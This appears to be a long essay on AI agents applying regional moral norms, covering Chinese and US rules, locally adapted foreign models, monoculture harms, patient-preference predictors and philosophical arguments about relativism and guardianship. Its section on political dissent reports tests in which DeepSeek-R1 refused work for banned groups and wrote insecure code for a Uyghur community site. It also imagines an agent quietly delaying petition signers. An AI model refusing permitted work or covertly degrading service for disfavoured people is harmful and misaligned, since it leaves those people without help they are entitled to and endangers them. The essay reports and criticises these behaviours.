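The software shows how a norm can affect actions without changing a model's views or the way it talks. If the food rules required a halal certificate for imported meat, the software would flag a shipment that lacked one, whether its model came from Abu Dhabi or California. This has advantages over a norm that a model has absorbed in training. Gulf News reports that each assessment can be traced to the rule behind it, and that officials remain accountable for final decisions. An importer who loses a shipment can therefore at least find out which rule to dispute.

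Traceability works best for rules that leave little to interpretation, such as a requirement to hold a certificate. If the government later translated a rule that carers must be "of suitable character", somebody would have to define "suitable" before software could apply the rule, or leave the model to decide case by case. A rejected carer could trace the decision to the rule and still not know what standard of good character she had failed to meet. This problem would be more serious under the federal plan if agents made such decisions themselves.

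### Values required by law

China regulates the values of AI systems directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers and users to uphold "core socialist values". The 12 official values include patriotism, harmony, equality and the rule of law. The measures also prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity.

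A technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee turned this into tests in 2024. Developers had to assemble at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of them. They also had to assemble at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history, and the model could refuse no more than 5% of those. A developer therefore couldn't pass by making the model refuse all political questions. The model had to give answers, and separate content checks required those answers to be acceptable.

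These 2023 measures apply to services that generate text, images and other content for the public in China. They cover what an agent writes, such as its explanation for choosing a care home, but don't obviously cover the choice itself. An agent could rank care homes by price, family ties or party membership, and the ranking would raise an issue only if the resulting content did. The measures don't cover a company that uses a model internally without offering it to the public.

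In the United States, by contrast, President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that loses a contract for breaking these terms may have to pay for removing the system.

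The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the American founders, in pictures users requested. Few would call those pictures accurate, and a government may reasonably refuse to pay for a model that produces them. But the order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI, so its idea of neutrality includes a judgement about which ideas are partisan. A different administration could require neutrality in the same words but name different ideas as partisan.

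The order lets companies sell other models to everyone else, whereas China's measures cover services for the public. But a company may prefer to maintain one model, and the government's conditions could then affect what private customers get. Like China's measures, the order focuses on outputs. If an agency used a model to process applications for home care, the order would cover biased reasoning in the model's answers, but it has no rule about who should receive the care.

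| Rule | Whom it binds | Effect on words | Effect on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's universal red lines | Everyone who deploys its models | Forbid manipulation | Forbid use for persecution, mass surveillance and large-scale exclusion |
| OpenAI's consumer promises | OpenAI, in products such as ChatGPT | Keep facts the same and disclose omissions | Uncertain when an agent acts without listing its options |
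| China's 2023 measures | Providers and users of public services in China | Require core socialist values | Indirect, through the content an agent produces |
| The US order of 2025 | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Requires truthfulness and neutrality | Indirect, through outputs that somebody acts on |
| Abu Dhabi's machine-readable rules | Officials who assess applications | Very little | Help decide who gets a permit or certificate |

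The entry for OpenAI's consumer promises is uncertain because the company wrote them for a chatbot's answers. Suppose a law barred unmarried couples from sharing a flat, and a user asked ChatGPT for a list of flats. ChatGPT could add a notice that some flats were left out. If she instead asked an agent to rent a flat and it returned only a signed lease, there might be no list to attach the notice to. An equivalent promise for agents would have to cover the options an agent rejected because of a local rule, and the agent would have to tell the user about them before signing.

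### Regional models with foreign foundations

A country that wants its own model often starts with one that another developer built. In September 2026, Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, presented an Arabic-language model built by the Chinese developer MiniMax. Gordon expects more such combinations, since anyone can download powerful Chinese models for free and adapt them.

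The post-training formula suggests how foreign values could survive local training. In this example, two foreign models receive the same training as before, which gives the family home one extra point of reward, with β at 0.5. The model that originally recommended the family home 30% of the time now does so 76% of the time, but the one that started at 5% reaches only 28%. To raise the second model to 76%, the trainers would have to roughly double the difference in reward. If they judged their work by the training they had given, they could believe they had built the same regional norm into both models.

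Subjects that the local training doesn't cover are a greater worry. A company that localises a model for the Gulf would naturally collect examples about family, religion and Emirati or Saudi law, but it might collect none about Taiwan or about whether a manager may read an employee's messages. On those subjects the model could keep whatever leaning its original developer gave it, and its fluent Arabic would make that leaning easy to overlook.

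The version of the foreign model that a country adapts also matters. The small Qwen model that Bladon and Bent tested showed a strong leaning towards China only after post-training. A developer who starts from the version before post-training may avoid that leaning, but has to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Starting from the post-trained version saves that work but keeps the values it learned.

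China's 2024 technical document told companies that built public services on another company's model to use one that had been filed with the authorities, which in effect kept out unregistered foreign models. Most countries can't do this because they have no domestic model good enough to insist on, but they can test the models they import. A Saudi ministry, for example, could give the original model and the Arabic version the same hundred requests for elder care, in Arabic and in English, and compare what each one booked.

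## What harm can follow when an agent acts on regional norms?

A ministry could compare two models' bookings to see how their choices differ, but the comparison wouldn't show whom the difference harms. If a chatbot tells a woman that families in her region usually take in an ageing parent, she can disagree, and her father stays where he is. An agent acting on the same assumption might give notice on his flat, and the landlord may have found another tenant by the time she objects.

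She may also see nothing to object to, because if the agent never asked the home-help agencies for a quote, her plan won't include home help. Her father, who has to move, isn't the agent's user and can't correct it.

Most of the harms researchers worry about are still predictions. Testers have found that a model wrote worse software for groups its home government dislikes, and doctors have described families overriding patients in line with local custom. But there seems to be no documented case of an agent injuring someone by acting on a regional norm.

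### One agent in place of many people

Suppose 70% of older people in a region want a care home to consult their children before admission, and 30% want their children kept out of the decision. Care-home managers are split in the same proportions, and each follows their own view. Then all the homes switch to the same agent, which always applies the majority norm.

| | Managers decide separately | One agent applies the majority norm |
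|---|---|---|
| Decisions that go against applicants who want their children consulted | 30% | 0% |
| Decisions that go against applicants who want privacy | 70% | 100% |
| Decisions that go against any applicant | 42% | 30% |
| Chance that an applicant who wants privacy can't get it from any of five homes | 17% | 100% |

All the agent's mistakes fall on the same people. An auditor who looked only at the number of mistakes would still recommend it, because it makes fewer overall. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) recounts Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's argument that such systematic exclusion is unfair to those people even when overall accuracy is high.

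The table probably overstates how well applicants fare with the managers. People who run care homes in one town talk to each other and may nearly all hold the norm, and an applicant who does find privacy finds it by luck. Asking each applicant what they want would work better than the approach in either column.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that decision-makers who share an algorithm can also make worse decisions on average, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what any one of them would otherwise use. Separate evaluators make different mistakes, so one employer may hire a good candidate whom another overlooked.

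*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) used standard fairness datasets to test how often the same people lose out with every decision-maker. This reliably happened more often when decision-makers shared training data. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups, so a regulator who compared only groups could miss some of it. When decision-makers shared a large general-purpose model, the results were mixed and depended on how they had adapted it.

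Those measurements don't involve regional norms. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) also warns against condemning shared algorithms because of a quick analogy with farming, where one disease can wipe out a single crop. It considers the objection that shared algorithms give people too little power to improve their prospects honestly and too much power to game the system. Both problems could arise here. An applicant could plead with a sixth manager but not with a sixth copy of the agent, or she might discover that typing "my children agree" satisfies every copy.

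### Living and dealing across borders

A nurse in Toronto sends money to her parents in Manila every month. An agent that manages her budget by Toronto's norms might classify the payments as gifts and cut them when money is short, although her parents rely on them for rent. Applying Manila's norms instead could also be wrong, since she may have moved partly to get away from them.

*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, identifies a similar weakness in medicine. AI has trouble predicting the preferences of patients who are unusual for their age or gender, or who are poorly represented in the training data because of migration or culture.

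Regional norms can also put a user at a disadvantage when two agents bargain. Suppose a care agency's agent opens at £30 an hour and a family's agent at £20. If each moves by £1 a round, they settle at £25. If the family's agent follows the norms of a region where haggling over a parent's care is shameful, it might move by £2 a round while the agency's agent still moves by £1, and they would settle at about £26.67. At 20 hours a week, the difference would cost the family roughly £1,700 a year, and the family would see only the final rate.

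Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025), in *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, raise a related problem from research on automated negotiation. If many agents bargain greedily, some users may bear most of the burden, and the total benefit of the contracts may fall. An agent that considers everyone's welfare could avoid this, but it might lose out to a greedy one. These are predictions about personal agents, and the £1,700 figure is only an illustration.

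### When dissent counts against someone

The best measurements of political harm come from programming tests. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 50 programming tasks and changed only the description of the client, which had no bearing on the task. When the client was Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, the model refused in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote the code.

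DeepSeek-R1 often drafted a detailed plan for the job before refusing. CrowdStrike ran the model without the filters that DeepSeek might add to its app, so the refusals came from the model itself.

Some of the code that the model did write was less secure. When the client was not described, 19% of its answers had security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the client was described as an industrial control system in Tibet. Each description received 250 answers, so the difference is about 20 flawed answers, and chance could produce a gap that large once or twice among the 121 descriptions tested. But CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code in connection with Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet more generally, and a 45% refusal rate is too high to be due to chance.

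In a follow-up, the testers asked for a website for a Uyghur community. The result looked finished, with a sign-up form and a page for managing accounts, but anybody could open that page and read the members' data. The website had severe flaws every time the testers repeated the request, while websites for a football fan club had much milder ones. An exposed membership list is dangerous for people whom a government persecutes, and a client who can't read code might not notice the problem.

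CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code. It suggests that training in party values may have taught the model to associate these groups with bad things, which then affected unrelated work, but it admits it can't establish the cause. The finding surprised some experts. Tom's Hardware quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University telling the *Washington Post* that people had worried about this "largely without evidence". Tom's Hardware also reports that the model refused 61% of requests on behalf of the Islamic State, which few people would want it to help. The other refusals are a problem because the model treats peaceful believers much as it treats the Islamic State.

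An AI agent that handles permits or benefits for a government could do something similar without refusing anyone. It could ask a person who had signed a petition for one more document, or send her file to a slow queue for manual review. Each delay would have a plausible reason, and she couldn't detect the pattern from her own case. An outside tester could submit pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant had signed the petition, much as CrowdStrike changed only the client, but would need the government's permission or a way to test without it.

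This harm is a prediction. The OECD's *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classifies the Emirati plan to move half of government to agents as a hazard rather than an incident, because no harm has occurred. An AI wrote the entry, which doesn't represent the OECD's official view, but the classification seems right. None of the reports on the plan shows an agent penalising dissent.

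### Patients who can't speak for themselves

Regions differ over whose wishes should prevail when a patient can no longer decide about treatment. *When advance directives clash with family consent* (Luo, Cho and Cho, 2026) compares South Korea with mainland China. In South Korea, doctors must follow a valid advance directive, a document in which the patient recorded their wishes beforehand, and relatives decide only if there isn't one. Mainland China has no national rule that makes directives enforceable, so family consent is often the default. In Shenzhen, however, hospitals must respect a clear written or recorded wish once it is in the patient's medical record.

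A man who refuses a ventilator in a directive signed in Seoul may lose its legal protection when he visits his son in a Chinese city. An agent handling his hospital admission would have to check which law applies.

Family authority can cause serious harm even when no AI is involved. In *Translation of bioethics across cultural borders*, a geriatrician in mainland China describes a 97-year-old man who had said he didn't want a breathing tube if he was unlikely to recover. About a month later his condition worsened, and his son insisted that doctors do everything possible. They inserted a breathing tube, removed it, inserted it again and then cut an opening in his windpipe. He died soon afterwards.

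Could an agent represent such a patient better than his relatives do? For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, a paper for the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2025) had 15 people in Singapore train an agent to speak for them. Participants entered their goals, such as avoiding suffering, and rated how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. Then, in each of five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, they decided whether they wanted resuscitation, saw the agent's recommendation and gave feedback for the next round.

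The paper reports 86.7% agreement, or 65 of 75 decisions. But in nine of those, the participant had first chosen the opposite and then accepted the agent's answer. The agent matched participants' original choices in only 56 cases, or 75%. Giving everybody the majority's answer to each scenario would have matched 53, although this comparison slightly favours the majority rule because it uses the participants' own answers to find the majority. The study had too few participants to show that the personal training helped.

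The nine reversals are hard to interpret. Sim and colleagues suggest that the agent's explanations helped people reflect, and one participant said the agent gave her words for what she was feeling. The agent may also have persuaded some participants to accept its view. If its explanation had contained a regional assumption about being a burden on one's children, a participant could have accepted that assumption too.

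Participants also disagreed about what they owed their families. One widow thought resuscitation rarely worked, but she chose it in most scenarios so that her children would know somebody had tried. Another woman would rather trust the agent than relatives "that want you to live no matter what". Both women live in Singapore, so an agent that applied one norm about family to everyone there would have failed one of them.

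### A predictor trained on one patient

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose a more ambitious system called the P4. Developers would train a language model on material from one patient, such as her emails, health records and questionnaire answers. If she lost the ability to decide, doctors and relatives could use it to predict what she would have wanted, including how much say she would give her family.

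An earlier proposal would predict a patient's wishes from group characteristics. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* lists ethnicity, religion and geographical location among them. Earp and colleagues argue that this method could be accurate only for people whose preferences are close to their group's average. The P4 is meant to serve people with less typical preferences too. An imperfect P4 could still be useful, since the research they cite finds that relatives predict patients' choices only slightly better than chance when the best treatment is unclear.

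*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) responds to the P4's many critics. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox worry that the model could default to the most common view in its original training data. It would then attribute other people's preferences to a patient with unusual wishes. The paper replies that developers can adjust how much weight the model gives to the patient's own data, and that only experiments can show whether this works.

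Other critics fear that grieving relatives would feel pressured by a number from a computer and might think they had to prove it wrong. The team would keep the P4 optional and leave people responsible for the decision. Heidi Mertes would rather spend the money on advance directives. The team answers that decades of promoting those have had limited success. That is a fair reply, but a P4 that relied on questionnaires would also have difficulty getting people to fill them in.

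Starke and Jox have since helped build a simpler prototype. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland, and Earp and colleagues report that the prototype's accuracy reached 70.6%, at least as high as typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. That figure doesn't show how well the prototype predicts unusual wishes, so developers should report accuracy separately for patients who differ from their group.

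A P4's training data could also contain a hidden regional norm. One suggested source of that data is the treatment decisions in a patient's health records, but the patient may not have made them. *The attitudes about life-sustaining treatment among cardiac surgery ICU patients* reports that in a Chinese intensive care unit, 78.1% of the patients who gave up treatment did so at their family's suggestion, and only one patient made the decision personally. Patients' and relatives' attitudes to treatment matched only moderately. A P4 trained on such records could learn what the family wanted and present it as the patient's own preference.

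### Who can answer for the decision?

If an agent moves the father out of his flat because of a norm, somebody should be able to explain the decision and take responsibility for it. Philosophers discuss this as "meaningful human control", an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons. Kuilman and colleagues use a version with two conditions. The first, called tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people involved, so that it acts differently when those reasons change. The second is that its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and its social role and can reasonably answer for what it does.

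A person can be responsible even if they were not in control when something went wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and then drive.

Kuilman's team doubt that personal assistants can easily meet these conditions. Designers would have to specify what an assistant must and mustn't do, but its work may range from buying gifts to negotiating a job, and the duties change with the stakes. An assistant that follows what its user would want if she were better informed may make choices she can't understand, so she won't know when to step in. If she checks everything, she loses the benefit of an assistant. Paying for the service and accepting its terms don't make her able to answer for what it does.

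They wrote before Dots and Muse existed, and they complained in part that nobody had defined the purpose of such products. Approval steps and action logs only partly address their complaint.

A norm that an agent learned in training is likely to fail the tracing condition, because nobody chose it. A norm that a ministry wrote into the agent's instructions is easier to trace, but the agent may then respond to the ministry's reasons and ignore the daughter's. An agent can be under someone's control without being under its user's control. Kuilman and colleagues give the example of an assistant that leaves flights out of a traveller's options because other people's interests outweigh her wish to arrive quickly.

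Requiring a person to approve serious decisions would help with both problems if that person saw the alternatives and had time to consider them. Several of Sim's participants wanted a doctor or relative to make the final decision. But six of the 15 couldn't name anyone they would trust to decide for them, and people in that position have the most use for an agent.

### A foreign default for everyone

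Removing regional norms from agents would also cause harm, because other norms would replace them. Suppose the care homes bought an agent that left children out of admissions decisions by default, because that is usual where its developer is based. It would go against the 70% who want their children consulted, while the agent with the local norm went against the other 30%. Arif's team found this kind of mismatch only in models' advice, so the harm from agents' decisions is again a prediction.

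In medicine, an agent that applied a foreign default could shut out relatives whom a patient wanted to involve. *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care* describes a general emphasis on family involvement across East Asia. An agent that considered only the patient's own comfort would have overruled the Singaporean widow, who had thought about her choice and made it for her children's sake. Earp and colleagues note that even in the United States, concern for one's family is usually a large part of what a patient wants.

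The local default therefore seems better for everyday matters, but counting the people on each side isn't enough for serious decisions. A majority that dislikes a foreign default can complain together or persuade its government to act, but someone who rejects a local norm may find that her neighbours, her relatives and the law all support the agent's decision.

In those cases the agent should look for the person's own wishes before it uses anybody's default. Luo and colleagues propose such a search for hospitals, with a target of 30 to 60 minutes for an initial search in an emergency department and two hours for a full search on a ward. Doctors would follow a directive if they found one. Otherwise they would turn to a representative the patient had appointed or, if there was none, to the next of kin. Two of the researchers applied the procedure to 12 scenarios drawn from published cases,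 but no hospital has tested it. An agent could search faster, but it would find nothing if nobody had asked the father what he wanted while he could still answer.

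## Do a region's norms have moral authority over the people who live there?

If nobody has asked an ageing father what he wants, an agent may fall back on the local custom that adult children take in their parents. But the fact that a custom is widespread doesn't by itself oblige his daughter to follow it or entitle the agent to arrange her life around it.

Norms also differ in how much they demand. Tipping in a restaurant costs a few pounds, while housing a parent can take up years of someone's life. A rule that a woman needs a male guardian's consent to travel or marry gives her father, husband or brother control over those decisions. An argument for following local norms may work for one of these and fail for another, so we test each argument on all three.

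### From disagreement to tolerance

People often notice that societies disagree about morality and conclude that outsiders should leave each society alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) separates three claims that this reasoning runs together:

- Societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, and these disagreements are much more significant than their agreements (descriptive relativism).
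- Moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group (metaethical relativism).
- We should not interfere with people who act on moral judgements we reject, if we can't resolve the disagreement rationally (tolerance).

Disagreement alone doesn't make moral truth relative. Societies have also disagreed about what causes malaria, but the cause doesn't vary by country. A relativist needs the further premise that some basic moral disagreements would remain even if everyone were reasonable and well informed. Opponents of relativism think that at least one side has usually made a factual or logical mistake or been swayed by self-interest. Even if some disagreements would remain, a sceptic could conclude that nobody knows any moral truths, so the relativist has to answer the sceptic too.

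Societies may also disagree less about basic values than they seem to. The philosopher David Wong (1998) notes in *Descriptive relativism* that societies with the same values may need to apply them differently because their conditions differ. A good daughter may have to take her father in if there are no pensions or carers, but may not need to if there is reliable home help. Wong adds that relativists can point to disputes that are harder to explain this way, such as whether it is right to eat animals.

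Relativism doesn't imply tolerance. If all moral truth is relative, "people should be tolerant" may be true in one society and false in another, so relativism would give a society that believes in imposing its values no reason to stop. To get from relativism to tolerance, Wong once proposed adding the principle that we shouldn't interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. If another society restricts its press for the good of the community, and our case for a free press rests on values it doesn't share, we may be unable to justify interfering.

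The argument relies mainly on that principle, and what the principle requires depends on who is owed a justification. If a foreign company interferes with a society by refusing to enforce its guardianship rule, the company may owe that society a justification. But an agent that blocks a woman's application until her brother approves is interfering with her, so it would owe her one too.

### What a relativist can say in reply

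In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman compares right and wrong to motion. A passenger asleep on a train is motionless relative to her seat but moving relative to the platform, and it makes no sense to ask whether she is really moving. Similarly, Harman thinks an act is right or wrong only relative to a moral framework, a set of demands that a person has strong reasons to follow.

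On Harman's account, a norm applies to someone only if she has strong reasons to follow it. Living in a region doesn't guarantee that she does, so the account gives regional norms less support than it seems to. A daughter who has never accepted that children must house their parents could argue that the norm is part of her neighbours' moral framework but not hers.

The account also has an uncomfortable implication. Harman asks his students about invulnerable Martians who don't care about human beings and have no reason not to harm them. A thorough relativist has to say that it wouldn't be wrong for the Martians to harm us. By the same reasoning, an official who truly had no reason to care about women would escape criticism.

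Wong's view is more moderate and probably the best reply a relativist has. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, he argues that more than one morality is true or most justified, but not all are. He grew up in a Chinese American family in the Midwest, with a mother who thought that meeting one's responsibilities, especially to family, mattered more than the American pursuit of happiness. He partly agreed with her. Wong argues that relationships and personal autonomy are both compelling values, and that two societies can rank them differently without either being mistaken.

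According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wong also thinks any adequate morality has to promote both social cooperation and individual flourishing, and has to let people act effectively in their own lives. A society can accept a morality that doesn't meet these conditions. A duty to house one's parents could easily meet them. The guardianship rule probably doesn't, because it denies half the adults in a society the power to act for themselves. The conditions are general enough, though, that the rule's defenders would dispute this.

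Relativists of either kind have to explain why the relevant group is a region. The daughter may also belong to a church, a profession and a generation, each with its own view of what she owes her father. The encyclopedia contrasts seeing the world's cultures as the neat, separate blocks of a Mondrian painting with seeing them as the tangled lines of a Jackson Pollock. If they are more like the Pollock, a region isn't a single group with one moral framework.

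### Four arguments for following local norms

A developer can defend local norms without appealing to relativism. Each argument below is a reason for an agent to follow the norms of the region where it acts, and a person who believes in universal moral truths could accept any of them.

| Argument | First premise | Second premise | Third premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | People plan around what they expect others to do | A shared norm lets them predict one another | An agent that breaks the norm upsets their plans |
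| Local knowledge | Norms that last often solve real local problems | Residents understand those problems better than a distant developer | The agent has no better way to find out |
| Collective self-determination | A people is entitled to govern itself | This includes settling its own social rules | The norm is a rule that the people settled |
| Resistance to foreign domination | Powerful outsiders have often imposed their values on weaker peoples | An agent with foreign defaults does this on a small scale | People are entitled to resist it |

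Coordination is a strong argument for following local norms on tipping. A waiter in New York takes the job expecting tips to make up much of his pay, so an agent that leaves nothing deprives him of money he was counting on. In Tokyo, where a tip would embarrass the waiter, the agent should leave nothing. The argument also has some force for housing a parent, since a father who expected a room in his daughter's home may have saved nothing for care. That is a reason for her to warn him early and help him make another plan, but it may not be a reason to take him in. The argument is weakest for guardianship, because officials need to know whose signature to look for, and the woman's own would do just as well.

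The need to coordinate can also keep a bad norm in place. Suppose two people who meet each gain 1 if they both follow an old norm, 3 if they both follow a better one, and nothing if they follow different ones. A person then gains by switching only if more than a quarter of the people they meet have already switched. Individuals may wait decades for each other to go first, but a company whose agents act for a third of the population could pass that threshold with one software update. Everyone else would then do better by switching too, although nobody had given the company the right to choose the new norm.

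Local knowledge may explain a custom that puzzles outsiders. If the nearest care home is three hours away and none of its staff speak the local dialect, taking a parent in makes sense. But that reason disappears if a home-help agency opens nearby, and an agent that has learned only the custom won't account for the change. The women who have had to ask for a guardian's consent know the most about the burdens of guardianship, but they may have had little say in making the rule. Residents' knowledge is therefore a reason to consult those women.

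Wong thinks we should investigate other moral traditions seriously before dismissing them, because we tend to favour our own group. This is good advice for a developer, but it doesn't require anyone to obey those traditions.

The argument from self-determination is strongest when a people has decided something collectively. A law passed by parliament that makes adult children support their parents has a better claim to represent the country's will than a custom nobody voted on, although a law about maintenance payments doesn't cover spare rooms. Nobody decided on tipping that way, and little would be lost if an agent ignored the argument there. Where women had no vote or other say in the guardianship rule, the third premise is false. If they had a vote and lost, the majority would still need a further argument for controlling whom an adult marries.

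Some defenders of collective rights don't think those rights come from the interests of individuals. *Collective Rights in Multination States* (2004) argues that a liberal theory should abandon ethical individualism, which treats individuals as the ultimate source of moral claims, to make room for recognizing nations. But that argument is about writing the rights of peoples into the constitutions of the states that contain them. A nation could have such rights against that state without having the right to give a man control of his sister's passport.

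### Who is dominating whom?

The argument from foreign domination takes more history to explain than the others. Many American Indian groups don't want the US Supreme Court to review their councils' decisions under the Bill of Rights. In *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* (1998), Will Kymlicka finds that many Indian leaders endorse human rights but distrust the court, which historically legitimised the seizure of their land and had no Indian judges. Outsiders could mistake this distrust for a rejection of individual rights. Congress extended federal review in 1968 despite loud opposition from most Indian groups.

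People may accept a standard but object to who enforces it. A family might resent a Californian company's AI agent for questioning a guardianship rule, but welcome the same questions from a local women's organisation. Their resentment would be a good reason for the company to involve local people in designing the agent, but it would not show that the rule was just.

A foreign default also matters more for some norms than for others. An agent that leaves an American-style tip in Japan causes some awkwardness, but one that steers families across a whole country towards care homes could gradually change how people there grow old.

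Domination can also come from within a country. Kymlicka cites the Chewa majority's treatment of the Yao in Malawi and the Han majority's treatment of Tibetans in China. A national government that localises an agent might build in the capital's customs and impose them on a minority with different ones. The argument from domination would then support the minority against its own state.

Kymlicka also warns against assuming that those who speak for a group's traditions speak for the group. Powerful members may invoke tradition to protect their position, while members who demand individual rights often want a say in what the tradition means. A developer who asks a community about guardianship will probably hear from the guardians before hearing from the people under guardianship.

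### Human rights and group rights

The main opponents of deference to local norms think that every person has certain rights, whatever the local custom, because people everywhere need protection from those who have power over them. They can also point to a good deal of moral agreement across societies. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, versions of the Golden Rule appear in the *Analects* of Confucius and in Buddhist texts, and many otherwise different societies prohibit lying, stealing and killing. This agreement is too general to settle specific questions, such as whether a daughter owes her father a room.

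Kymlicka accepts universal rights but thinks they are not enough. A state can encourage so many settlers to move into a minority's homeland that the minority loses control of it, without violating anyone's individual rights. He points out that Western countries restrict immigration for much the same reason that minorities want to restrict settlement, so it is hypocritical to call only the minorities "communal". He would therefore give minorities additional rights over things like land, language and self-government.

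Kymlicka distinguishes "external protections" from "internal restrictions" to stop these rights from becoming a means of oppression. External protections limit what outsiders can do to a group, for example by requiring public-service agents to work in a minority's language. An internal restriction limits the freedom of the group's own members, including their freedom to question its traditions. Requiring those agents to wait for a guardian's consent would be an internal restriction, which Kymlicka's liberalism generally gives a group no right to impose. *The Subject of Minority Rights* (Palma, 2013) examines the distinction critically.

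The duty to house a parent is harder to classify, because the same wording could lead an agent to restrict people or to help them. An agent that helps a family apply for a grant to build an extra bedroom restricts nobody. If it refuses to book a care home until every child has declined to take the parent in, it restricts the children. A developer therefore has to look at what the agent does with the norm.

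### Okin's objection

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin (1998), in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, argues that Kymlicka's test misses most of the ways cultures restrict women. He looks for discrimination in law and public life, such as denying women education or the vote, but much of the control happens at home, through fathers, husbands and sometimes older women. Okin thinks virtually no culture, including Western majority cultures, would pass his test if he applied it to private life.

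Okin's objection applies to the duty to house a parent. The norm is worded for "adult children", but she observes that families commonly expect women to do all or most of the unpaid work. If sons pay a share of the bills while daughters give up their jobs, a norm that sounds equal restricts women far more than men. An agent that divides tasks by who has done them before would repeat this pattern, even if nobody had mentioned sex in its instructions.

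Okin also denies that outsiders invented such complaints. She cites the programme from the UN's 1995 conference on women in Beijing, which calls on states to protect human rights "regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems". In her view, it showed that thousands of activists from poorer countries wanted an end to cultural excuses for women's oppression.

In his reply, *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?* (2001), Chandran Kukathas agrees with her that feminism and multiculturalism are in tension, but he favours far more toleration of groups that don't share liberal values. Saskia Sassen's reply, *Culture Beyond Gender* (1999), stresses that men and women in a minority may both suffer discrimination from the majority. Reducing that discrimination might weaken the demand for group rights and help women to challenge the norms that oppress them.

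Okin wrote that women in a highly patriarchal minority might be better off if their culture gradually disappeared or, preferably, reformed itself. She also proposed including younger women in negotiations about group rights, because older women may have come to support the existing rules. Homi Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, thinks this proposal smacks a little of "divide and rule". He adds that liberalism isn't so foreign to many formerly colonised peoples, and that accepting it isn't simply a matter of generation.

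These replies are good reasons not to treat a region as uniformly oppressive, but they don't refute Okin's point about private life. If liberal ideas already have local supporters, as Bhabha suggests, an agent that enforces the most conservative version of a local norm takes sides in a local argument. A developer who wants to know what people in a region think about guardianship should ask young women, but also older women and men, and shouldn't assume that any one of these groups speaks for the region.

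### What it takes to leave

Many liberals would give groups more power over their members if the members could leave. They disagree about what makes someone able to leave, as Kymlicka explains in *Liberal Theories of Multiculturalism*. Kukathas thinks a formal legal right to leave is enough. Raz thinks people also have to know what other options exist and have the skills to succeed elsewhere. Okin thinks even these conditions are not enough for many women, and that the state has to act against the sexist practices and stereotypes that keep them from leaving.

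A user can usually leave a shopping agent by closing her account, though she may lose a profile that took years to build. An agent that runs a public service is harder to leave. Suppose a government's agent handles every passport application and asks women for a guardian's consent. If the government opened an office with a human clerk, a woman could avoid the agent, but she would still be subject to the rule if the clerk applied it too. She would need a passport to move abroad and escape the rule.

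Saudi Arabia required women to have a guardian's permission to travel, and its government's Absher app let men grant or withdraw that permission from their phones. The government relaxed the rule in 2019 for women over 21. With Absher, a man made each decision and the software carried it out. An AI agent could go further. It could infer from past decisions that a guardian would probably refuse, and turn down the woman's request without asking him.

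When people can't leave a service, their continued use of it is almost no evidence of whether they accept its norms. A ministry could report that 98% of women use its passport agent and that few complain, but both figures would be the same if most of those women hated a rule it enforces. An exemption, or an appeal to a person with the power to set the rule aside, would help even if people still couldn't leave.

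### Preferences formed without an alternative

Some people subject to a norm say they accept it. Kukathas judges the legitimacy of a way of life by whether the people in it are prepared to acquiesce in it. Okin objects that they may acquiesce because they lack power, or because they have learned since childhood to think of themselves as inferior. In the second case, their acceptance could be sincere.

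Philosophers call such preferences adaptive, because people have adapted their wishes to their limited options. The philosopher Jon Elster took the title of his 1983 book, *Sour Grapes*, from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished the fox's change of taste from deliberately learning to want less, as an injured runner might do by taking up chess. The fox doesn't notice that his tastes have changed, and he might change his mind if he could reach the grapes.

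Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), responds by giving less weight to what people say they are satisfied with. She lists capabilities that every government should secure for its citizens, including bodily health and some control over one's surroundings. People remain free not to use them. A person who is fasting, unlike one who is starving, has food available and chooses not to eat it. By this standard, the guardianship rule is unjust even if every woman accepts it, because none of them could choose otherwise. The standard gives no reason to object when a daughter who could afford a good care home for her father chooses to take him in.

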